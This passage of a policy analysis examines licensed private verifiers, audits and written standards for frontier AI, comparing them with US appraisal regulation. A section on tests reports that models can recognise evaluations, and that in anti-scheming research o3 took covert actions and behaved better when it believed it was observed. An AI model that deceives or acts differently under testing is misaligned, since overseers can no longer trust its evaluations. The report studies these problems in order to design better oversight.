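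Its successor was H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill has three sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since 23 July, when the House referred the bill to two committees.

The duty to hire a verifier applies only to "very large" developers. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, over the past three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending have the lighter duty of publishing a safety framework and hiring an outside auditor each year to check that they follow it.

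#### The goal and the licence

Verifiers would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of both. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the incident in one of several ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

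This leaves a lot to the verifier's judgment. A developer that expects its model to speed up medical research could use that benefit to justify a substantial risk of disaster, and two honest verifiers could weigh the benefit against the risk differently. The decision is partly political, but the bill gives it first to a private organisation.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would issue the licences. An applicant would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, how it would get faults corrected, and how its methods would keep up with the technology. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Unlike USPAP, the private criteria would therefore need government approval before they took effect.

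It is less clear how approval would work for later changes. The Under Secretary could require verifiers to submit each new test. But if a verifier could change its tests under a general promise to keep them current, the result would be close to dynamic incorporation.

The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if, for example, the verifier loses its independence, its methods become obsolete, or models it verified turn out to fall short of the goal. In the last case, the verifier can keep its licence if it proves that it reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report faults in writing.

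#### What happens when a verifier finds a fault

A developer must give its verifier timely access, on request, to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer may impose security rules if they are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. In its report, the verifier must describe any significant limit on its access. The review also covers models that the developer uses internally and has not released.

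Suppose a verifier finds that a model gives too much help to someone designing a pathogen, and recommends a stronger filter. The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot see the final version first and negotiate softer wording. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must pass this opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report.

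Verifiers must report at least every six months and send a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident.

The bill does not expressly require the developer to install the filter. Developers face penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to report, but the list of violations does not include rejecting a verifier's advice. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might close the gap.

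The government's power is much clearer in an emergency. A verifier that sees an imminent catastrophic risk must notify the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it after making a new finding. Anyone who breaks an order faces penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully can be imprisoned for up to ten years.

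This would be the government's only procedure for restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would welcome that after the government's improvised use of export controls in June. Officials could still restrict models under other laws for other reasons.

#### The November revision and Anthropic's draft

Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The update provides for guaranteed access, government assignment of evaluators and corrective orders. Corrective orders would deal with the rejected filter in the example above, where the fault is serious but disaster is not imminent. Having the government assign evaluators would be a bigger change, because developers would no longer choose who examined them.

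Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that evaluators would not need a licence. To block a model, the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary acts first and a court reviews the order later. Anthropic's bill would also leave the government no licence to revoke if an evaluator did careless work.

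### The states

Connecticut has gone furthest. Governor Ned Lamont signed an online safety act on 14 May 2026 that included a pilot programme for independent verification, due to begin on 1 July 2027, according to the auditing firm BABL AI. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) explains that the state's consumer protection department would run the pilot and could approve up to five verifiers to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. A policy institute would evaluate the results. A second act that year replaced these provisions with substantially similar ones, according to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Certification would help a company in court but would not fully protect it from liability.

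Virginia has directed a state commission to study the model. California's Senate Bill 813, which Fathom supported, would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met standards set by a private organisation that the attorney general had accredited. The bill failed in 2026.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside auditing, incident reporting or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. Connecticut's pilot might survive if it remained voluntary, since it would then impose no duty. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers for penalties. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the limits on state law and to the lack of a route for whistleblowers to report violations.

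### The auditing proposal of January 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) set out what a serious examination of an AI company would involve. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, had founded AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes such audits. The paper's four categories of risk cover more than catastrophes: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

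The authors compared audits using four "AI Assurance Levels":

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor still depends heavily on what the company provides and mostly reaches conclusions about a particular system. The authors recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI.
- Level 2 gives the auditor more confidential information, relies less on the company's own statements and looks at risks across the whole company. The authors wanted the leading developers to reach it soon.
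- Level 3 takes still less on trust. The authors did not think it was yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
- Level 4 would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company. It was not feasible either.

The levels matter because two audits can both be called independent yet deserve very different amounts of trust. At Level 1, a company that hid its worst results might pass. Verifiers' access under the FRONTIER Act looks closest to Level 2, since they could question staff and inspect internal records.

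Depending on the level of the audit, auditors might need to see a model's internal workings, how the company trained it, how the company divides its computing power, and the records of its safety decisions. They could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. Because models change often, auditors would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would expire when those assumptions no longer held.

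Brundage and colleagues proposed a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the audit board that supervises accounting firms. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need the government's final approval. The government would have a smaller role than in the FRONTIER Act.

The people behind these proposals are connected. The paper's many authors include Ball and employees of Fathom, testing organisations and the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks. In January, Fortune (2026) listed Fathom and the insurer among AVERI's funders. Their agreement on private verification is therefore weaker evidence than it might appear, and some of their employers could earn money from such verification.

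| Proposal or law | Who writes the criteria | Who licenses verifiers | What the public overseer may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield's regulatory markets | Private regulators, to meet public goals | Government | License regulators and hold them accountable |
| Ball's scheme | Competing private bodies | Government | Authorise and oversee the bodies |
| Fathom's model | Verifiers, to meet public goals | State or federal government | Authorise and oversee the verifiers |
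| Connecticut's pilot | State law sets the requirements | Consumer protection department | Approve up to five verifiers |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Verifiers, with federal approval and minimum requirements | Under Secretary of Commerce | Revoke licences, order assessments; the secretary may suspend models |
| Brundage and colleagues | Auditors, under standards from the "auditor of auditors" | Private accreditation | Approve the standards |

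### Would developers choose lenient referees?

The Institute for Law & AI objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. A verifier that refused to certify a large client could lose much of its income. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before 2008, because issuers of securities could shop around for the best rating.

AI verifiers may be in a weaker position than those agencies. Only a few companies would meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold, so losing one client would hurt a verifier more. Tech Policy Press noted that many testing organisations are small and could easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess. The July bill itself does not stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier with another licensed one.

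Advocates reply that licensing changes verifiers' incentives. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, wants a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that passed an unsafe model could lose its licence, and therefore all its clients. The bill also requires conflict-of-interest rules and an annual GAO report to Congress on whether verifiers are independent.

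These safeguards would help most with failures that happen often enough for someone to notice. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could earn fees for years before an accident exposed it. The Under Secretary would have to find weak assessments before a disaster, which is hard when experts disagree about how to measure the risks.

The bill also gives licensed verifiers immunity from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed. The exception is for deaths and serious injuries that result from a verifier's wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. One reason for the immunity is that few organisations would take the work if one disaster could bankrupt them. But a verifier that was merely careless would owe the victims nothing, which is hard to reconcile with Freedman's promise of accountability.

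Brundage and colleagues shared the concern about shopping for auditors. They proposed standard contract terms to prevent it, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also called for urgent work on payment methods that would make auditors less dependent on their clients.

Assigning verifiers, as Trahan's revision provides, addresses the cause more directly. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to rate certain securities, but the final Dodd-Frank Act only ordered a study, and the SEC never adopted the system. The Department of Veterans Affairs does assign appraisers for the home loans it guarantees, so neither the lender nor the borrower can pick a generous one. Assignment would work less well for AI if there were only two or three qualified verifiers, because the government would have little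 choice either.

### Insurance instead of certification

The Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. A verifier that underestimates a risk still collects its fee, whereas an insurer that does so may have to pay the claims. The insurer therefore has a reason to test a model carefully and charge more for a dangerous one. Developers could still choose their insurer, but an insurer that set its price too low would risk its own money.

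That incentive is weakest for the worst disasters. An insurer cannot lose more than it owns, so beyond that point a larger catastrophe costs it nothing extra. Insurers also have little experience to base their prices on. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that they lacked data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are, and that some were excluding AI from their policies. It suggested a federal backstop for losses too large for the private market, similar to the one for nuclear accidents. A backstop would make cover easier to buy but would also reduce how much insurers stand to lose.

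Supporters of verification argue that insurance depends on it. One wrote in Fortune (2026) that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risks, and that licensed verifiers could provide one. CSIS also recommended licensing verifiers.

The two approaches could work together. If Congress required insurance, insurers could hire the verifiers. The verifiers' income would then come from companies that lose money when a model causes harm. Congress would still have to decide how much coverage a developer needs, and a public agency would have to judge models that could cause more damage than any policy would cover.

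## Can the safety of frontier AI be written into a standard?

A standard can cover part of frontier AI safety. People already know enough to write rules on how developers should test models, what records they should keep and when they should report problems. Setting a test score below which a model counts as safe is much harder, because tests go out of date within a year or two and models can sometimes detect when they are being tested.

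### Rules about conduct and rules about results

A standard can set out what people must do (a *standard of conduct*) or what they must achieve (a *standard of result*). USPAP is almost entirely a standard of conduct. An appraiser must research the property, analyse the evidence and keep a workfile, but the valuation does not have to come within, say, 5 percent of the eventual sale price. USPAP requires the result to be "credible", meaning worthy of belief, but a state investigator judges credibility mainly from the work behind the figure.

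This suits appraisal, because two honest appraisers can value the same property differently. Lenders can also check roughly whether the methods work by comparing thousands of appraisals with later sale prices. AI developers cannot check their estimates of catastrophic risk this way.

Most AI safety texts published so far are also about conduct. The European standard EN 18286 covers a company's internal procedures. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The EU's voluntary July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to assess serious risks and document how they did it.

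The California law and the EU code both expect developers to set thresholds for dangerous abilities, but let each developer choose its own. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' joint safety organisation, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To check for this, testers might ask novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without. They would then compare the two groups' success rates, but someone would still have to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

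The FRONTIER Act would write a standard for results into law. It would also express that standard in words, requiring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Hassabis's plan relies more on scores to define a frontier model and, eventually, to decide whether its developer may release it.

### How fast tests wear out

A benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The best model scored 43.9 percent when researchers published the test in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93 percent without cheating.

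Harder tests can become obsolete faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on reproducing results, on which AI systems succeeded roughly 20 percent of the time in 2024. Fifteen months later, they had almost no room left to improve on it. By comparison, the Appraisal Standards Board spent 19 months on the 2016–17 edition of USPAP.

METR rates models by the longest tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human professional would take. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without writing new tasks.

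The main safety problem with a saturated test is that it can no longer rule anything out. If a model fails a hard test of biological knowledge, the developer has some evidence that the model would be little use to an attacker. Once every new model passes, the test cannot distinguish a slightly helpful model from a very dangerous one. A standard that named the test would need a new edition, and developers might release several models before that edition was ready.

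### One model, two scores

Two honest testers can also get very different scores. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. The released version solved about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have given the model more computing power or better supporting software, and that the two tests used different sets of problems. OpenAI had also changed the model before releasing it.

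If the law had set a threshold of 20 percent, OpenAI's figure would have put o3 above it and Epoch's would have put it below. To prevent such disagreements, a standard would have to specify which version to test, with what tools, on which questions, and with how much computing power and how many attempts. These are rules of conduct for testers, so a standard of result cannot work without them. The standard would also have to specify how to handle uncertainty. Nguyen and colleagues complain that evaluators often leave uncertainty out of their results.

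### Models that recognise a test

A careful test can still mislead if the model behaves better during the test than in ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use. They asked models to tell the two apart, and scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline. Models spotted tests more easily in transcripts of an AI agent carrying out a task than in transcripts of a chat.

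This shows that models could recognise a test when asked, but not that they acted differently because of it. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) examined behaviour in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint project of OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research. They trained models to reason about written rules against deception before acting, then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information, in 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments.

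After the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested than when they did not. The training may have made o3 more honest, but the 0.4 percent probably understates how often it would deceive people in real use.

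A standard could therefore require testers to make tests resemble ordinary use and to report signs that a model recognised it was being tested. The standard's writers could not assume that a low score in testing would hold after release.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that avoids some of these problems. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, supported the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay calling for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

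Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log *p*, using the natural logarithm. The model's overall loss is the average over a long text, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would forbid developers to go below a certain value.

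Researchers take this measurement after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The measurement doesn't depend on how a finished assistant behaves, so they have less reason to worry that the model will recognise a test. Lorica (2026) noted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that pretraining loss has held up well as a measure of progress, while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

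OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, measured on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, calculates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

#### Kaplan's reply

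Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. In this second stage of training, developers reward a model for doing well at tasks such as solving science problems and writing code.

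*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
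| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also argued that companies could get round the limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, he wrote that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining might also lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considered more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and found evidence that faulty ones had contributed to recent incidents.

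*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates how a company could game a perplexity limit with a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but if it gives Z a probability of zero, its loss becomes infinite the first time a Z appears in the test text. An auditor would notice this trick immediately. Catching subtler tricks would require auditors who could read the training code and data and try to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

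#### How much of the proposal survives?

Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against using perplexity alone. But Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining. Kaplan also accepted that lower loss tends to guarantee a minimum level of ability. GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, and neither had the heavy reinforcement learning that went into o1 and o3.

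Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a cap would miss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as the best such models improved overall (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warned that the result might not hold for them, especially if a cap made companies put all their effort into other methods.

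Larsen and colleagues supported the cap anyway, as one part of a wider system. They worried that companies would keep finding better training methods while it was in force, then advance very quickly once someone lifted or broke it, but they thought the delay would be worth having.

The proposal also lacks most of what a standard needs. The two companies' numbers are not currently comparable because each measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Larsen and colleagues thought a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset, and a standards body could do that. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

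Kaplan would track three measures alongside loss: the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the actual dangers than loss is, but a capability index built from benchmarks will stop being useful when the benchmarks do, and no simple formula can measure how much AI speeds up research. Kaplan also wanted outside auditors working inside the companies.

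OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, and the choice of measure could decide which of them has to stop first. Their technical arguments may be sincere, but someone without a model at stake should check them before either measure becomes part of a standard.

California's law and the FRONTIER Act already use a training threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations to help determine whom they cover. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were assuming larger-scale pretraining is the path to more advanced AI. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic might still be covered, because one larger model would be enough to meet the FRONTIER Act's computing test. But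 a company could now build a leading model without ever reaching the threshold.

### Why some tests must stay secret

If developers can read a test's questions, they can train a model to answer them. They can also do this by accident, because models learn from huge collections of text that may include published tests. Some questions would also be dangerous to publish. A realistic test of whether a model can help design a pathogen may contain useful information for someone trying to make one.

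The Appraisal Standards Board publishes the exact wording of a proposed rule and answers comments on it. That process would not work for a secret test, because outsiders cannot comment properly on questions they have not seen. Outsiders found the errors in MMLU because anyone could read it. A secret test might contain just as many, and a developer whose model failed could not tell whether the model or the answer key was wrong.

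Appraisal has a partial solution in its licensing examination. The Qualifications Board publishes an outline of the subjects, but candidates do not see the questions in advance. An AI standards body could publish the abilities it tests for, the testing conditions, the scoring method and some sample questions, and invite comments on them. It could release harmless old questions once it had replaced them. Independent specialists with security clearance could check the unreleased questions for errors.

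The comparison has limits. Thousands of people take professional examinations, so examiners can spot a faulty question when strong candidates keep getting it wrong. Only a few companies build frontier models, so an AI tester has far less data.

The body would also have to keep its test questions secret from the companies that fund it. OpenAI funded the original FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions, though Epoch held some back for independent checks. This access does not prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, but a government relying on such a test would have to trust the company's word that it had not.

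### What could be written now

Nguyen and colleagues think a standards body should start by certifying companies' processes and continuous monitoring systems, rather than a model's score on a particular day. They also want it to say openly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to combine periodic in-depth reviews with automated monitoring and extra checks after a major release or a serious incident.

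An AI safety standard could include record-keeping requirements similar to USPAP's Record Keeping Rule. It could require a developer to record which version of a model it tested, under what conditions, and how hard the testers tried to bring out dangerous abilities. It could also require the developer to keep every result, including unfavorable ones. An auditor could check these records without first deciding what makes a model safe.

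Dario Amodei has proposed another rule of this kind. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. An auditor could check compliance from dates and usage logs. The rule would not depend on perplexity, but someone would have to define "advances the frontier" and choose the number of days.

The main objection to a written standard is that a company can follow every step and still release a dangerous model. Some of the failed thrifts had the written appraisals the rules required, but the appraisers had assumed full occupancy and top rents. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could turn into box-ticking. Auditors would need the freedom to choose their own tests and challenge the developer's reasoning, because more paperwork would not solve this problem.

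A standard of conduct also has to cover the decision to release a model. It could require the developer to write down, before testing begins, which results would stop the release and why. If the developer later wanted to release the model despite such a result, it would have to explain its reasons to someone outside the company with the authority to refuse. That person would still need to use judgement, but the developer could not quietly change its criteria after seeing the results.

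## Which parts of the appraisal arrangement would carry over to AI?

The division of work between private rule-writers and public enforcers would carry over to AI with little change. Legal recognition, the lending requirement and the fees would need redesigning. Oversight by committee and enforcement by the states would mostly not work. The main AI proposals are modeled on FINRA, not the appraisal bodies, so this table's conclusions are inferred from how appraisal has worked.

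| Feature of appraisal | Would it transfer? | What AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Different bodies write rules, license, punish and oversee | Yes | A federal agency to do most of what the states do |
| Congress names an existing private body | With changes | Recognition that an agency can withdraw |
| Lenders need appraisals that follow the standard | With changes | A legal condition on releasing a model or using it internally |
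| The people regulated pay fees | With changes | A compulsory levy, because so few companies would pay |
| Several agencies share the overseer's seats | Only as advisers | One agency that decides |
| States enforce the rules | Mostly not | Federal enforcement, with a smaller role for states |

### Keeping the jobs separate

The Foundation's boards can write a rule that favours established appraisers, but they cannot suspend a competitor's licence. This limit would matter more in AI, where employees of rival developers might sit on the board and their companies could profit if a penalty kept a competitor's model off the market. Leaving punishment to government would also avoid the court fights over FINRA and the horse-racing authority.

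Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would let the private body enforce its own rules, using different staff from those who design the tests. Thomas argues that developers want their rivals scrutinised, so some company would always support enforcing any given standard. This rivalry would probably produce complaints, but it is a poor reason to trust the penalties the body imposes. Thomas reduces much of that risk by leaving suspensions and large fines mainly to the government. The private body could then examine developers and order extra tests, while a public agency decided whether to stop a model.

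Thomas also suggests licensing the "safety officers" who approve a developer's evaluations. Like an appraiser's licence, this would make a named person answerable for the work. But a safety officer would depend on a single employer, while an appraiser who loses one lender's business can work for others. The licence would help most if other developers and auditors wanted to hire people who had refused to approve an evaluation.

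### Recognising a body without making it permanent

Congress named the Foundation in Title XI, and the Subcommittee cannot transfer the Foundation's work to anyone else. An AI law could instead set conditions and let an agency recognise any body that met them, as the SEC does for accounting standards.

The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' existing safety organisation, and the planned Standards Authority could both be candidates for the Foundation's role. According to Lawfare, every major developer except xAI belonged to the Forum, but it had no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. It would be sensible to wait until one of the two bodies has published a standard, as the Foundation had by 1989.

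Recognition could expire after five years unless the agency renewed it. However, the threat to withdraw it would be weak if no other body was ready to take over. Copyright could also make the recognised body harder to replace. The Foundation owns USPAP, so a successor might have to write a new standard or buy the old one. An AI law could prevent this by requiring the recognised body to let the government and any successor use its text for free. Developers and the public could then also read it for free.

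### What would make developers comply?

Appraisers follow USPAP partly because lenders need appraisals that comply with it. There are several ways to put similar pressure on AI developers.

The government could start with its own purchases. Thomas points out that the president could make federal contracts conditional on meeting standards approved by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, without waiting for Congress. But a developer that sold little to the government could ignore the condition, and officials who badly wanted a particular model might waive it.

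A law on market access would reach further. For foreign models, Thomas would bar cloud companies and resellers from offering a model unless the private body had certified the American version. This resembles the lending rule, because a business between the developer and the customer would have to check the certificate. It would not cover people who download an open model and run it on their own computers, and Thomas accepts that it would cover businesses better than individuals.

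Insurance would work as a gate only if the law required developers to buy it. Liability applies after someone has been hurt, and a developer that expected to win in court, or to go bankrupt anyway, might risk going without insurance.

Two features of the lending rule would be dangerous to copy. The first is its exemption for small loans. A small loan limits what the bank can lose, but a model can do serious harm even if its developer has little revenue. The second is that the rule applies only when there is a transaction. A developer can use a powerful model for its own research without selling it, so the requirement would have to cover internal use. Thomas and the FRONTIER Act would both cover it.

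### One overseer or nine?

The Subcommittee will have nine members once its two new agencies take their seats. Under the U.S. Code, it decides by majority, so five members will have to agree. Members told GAO that they could not act without their home agencies' approval. This slows down a body that mostly monitors and makes grants, and it would be a bigger problem for one that had to rule on a safety test before the next model came out.

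Thomas calls multi-agency committees "cumbersome" and would build a single supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center could stay in the Commerce Department but leave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not regulate. Thomas notes that the SEC lacks technical expertise and does not have the security clearances to judge biological or cyber threats.

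The best argument for a committee is that no single agency understands all the risks. But the supervisor could consult health, energy and intelligence officials within a fixed time, without giving each agency a vote. Some of those agencies would also buy frontier models, which is another reason not to let them decide.

Thomas argues that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, presidents can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. If so, a president could control a committee by replacing several agency heads, although this would take more time and attract more attention than replacing one.

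### Why the states are a poor fit

States can divide the supervision of appraisers because tens of thousands of appraisers do similar work in local markets. Many of the checks are also simple. For example, a state employee can check a trainee's course certificates. Since 1 January 2026, a trainee has needed 87 hours of courses, including eight on valuation bias and fair housing, under the rules in the Alabama Real Estate Appraisers Board's *The Appraisal Qualifications Board (AQB) Adopted New Education Requirements* (2026).

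Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes rare skills and sometimes a security clearance. Fifty states would compete for the same few experts to test the same few models. A weak state appraisal programme also does most of its damage within that state, but a model that one lax state approved could reach users everywhere.

States could still receive incident reports, protect whistleblowers and sue companies that broke the rules. These powers would provide some protection if a federal agency stopped enforcing the standard for political reasons.

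### What happens when a company stops paying?

The 89,618 credentials on the national register would bring in about $3.6 million a year at $40 each. The Subcommittee would lose 20 percent of that sum only if nearly 18,000 credentials lapsed. If five AI companies paid equal shares of a budget, it would fall by 20 percent when one company left.

Appraiser fees make up only about 39 percent of the Subcommittee's revenue, and most of the rest comes from appraisal management companies. A company that used 10,000 appraisers would owe $250,000, or 2.7 percent of the Subcommittee's total revenue in 2025. The Subcommittee would depend on that company more than on any single appraiser, but much less than an AI standards body funded by five developers would depend on each of them. The company would also be legally required to pay.

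The number of appraisers can still fall. According to the Appraisal Subcommittee, the register has shrunk by 26 percent from its year-end peak of 121,407 credentials in 2007. This decline costs money, but no single appraiser can use it to bargain over a rule.

Suppose an AI standards body spends $100 million a year and five companies each contribute $20 million. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so if one company left, the body would lose enough money to pay about 20 engineers. The other four would each have to pay 25 percent more to make up the difference. A company might influence the board without leaving, because the board would know the company could withdraw its funding over a test it hated.

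The Foundation avoids this problem by selling publications and courses to many customers. An AI body could not fund itself through sales to developers, because five companies buying a standard at USPAP's price of $35 would bring in only $175.

#### Levy, appropriation or endowment

A levy set by law is the best way to fund both the standard-setter and its overseer. The companies would still provide the money, but none could withdraw it during a dispute. According to the unsigned summary of *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, industry funding would also let a private body pay market wages, free of government salary limits. A levy would keep that advantage.

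Thomas would charge the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The law would set a minimum and maximum rate as a share of spending on computing. The levy would reach more of the industry, but there are also few large cloud companies, and some, such as Google, build frontier models. The levy would protect the body mainly because payment would be compulsory. A $100 million reserve would also help, since it could cover the loss of one company paying $20 million a year for five years.

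Under the U.S. Code's *Roster of State, certified, licensed, and credentialed trainee appraisers*, the Subcommittee can raise its $40 fee to as much as $80 if its parent council agrees, and must consider adjusting the fee for inflation at least every five years. An AI overseer could also adjust its levy within limits. The law should fix the overseer's share separately, so that the private body could not weaken supervision by cutting the overseer's budget.

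An annual appropriation would make the overseer financially independent of the companies but would let Congress punish it for an unpopular decision. That risk is more acceptable for a public agency than for the people writing technical tests. A one-time appropriation to start both bodies, like the $5 million advance to the Subcommittee in 1989, would carry less risk.

An endowment would protect the standard-setter from both companies and politicians, but it would have to be very large. If the body could safely spend 4 percent of it each year, a $100 million budget would require $2.5 billion, or $500 million from each of five companies. A smaller endowment could pay the people who write the specifications, and a levy could cover the expensive tests. Either way, a body with guaranteed income would have little reason to fear losing a grant, so the overseer would need some other power over it.

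### One weakened rule under two laws

Suppose Congress makes a private board's standards binding on frontier developers. One standard requires an outside laboratory to test, before each release, whether the model helps novices plan a biological attack. Developers complain that the test delays releases by weeks. On 1 March 2027 the board votes to exempt, from 1 April, any model that its developer considers similar to one already tested.

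The table compares a close copy of Title XI with a law that requires an agency's approval. It uses the SEC's deadlines for FINRA's rules for the approval law, since Thomas does not say how long approval should take. It is based on the assumption that the agency publishes the proposal on the day of the vote. The emergency order lasts as long as a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act.

| Law | Overseer's action | Time | Who can block it or make it useless |
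|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of Title XI | Comment on the draft | Days or weeks | The board can ignore the comment |
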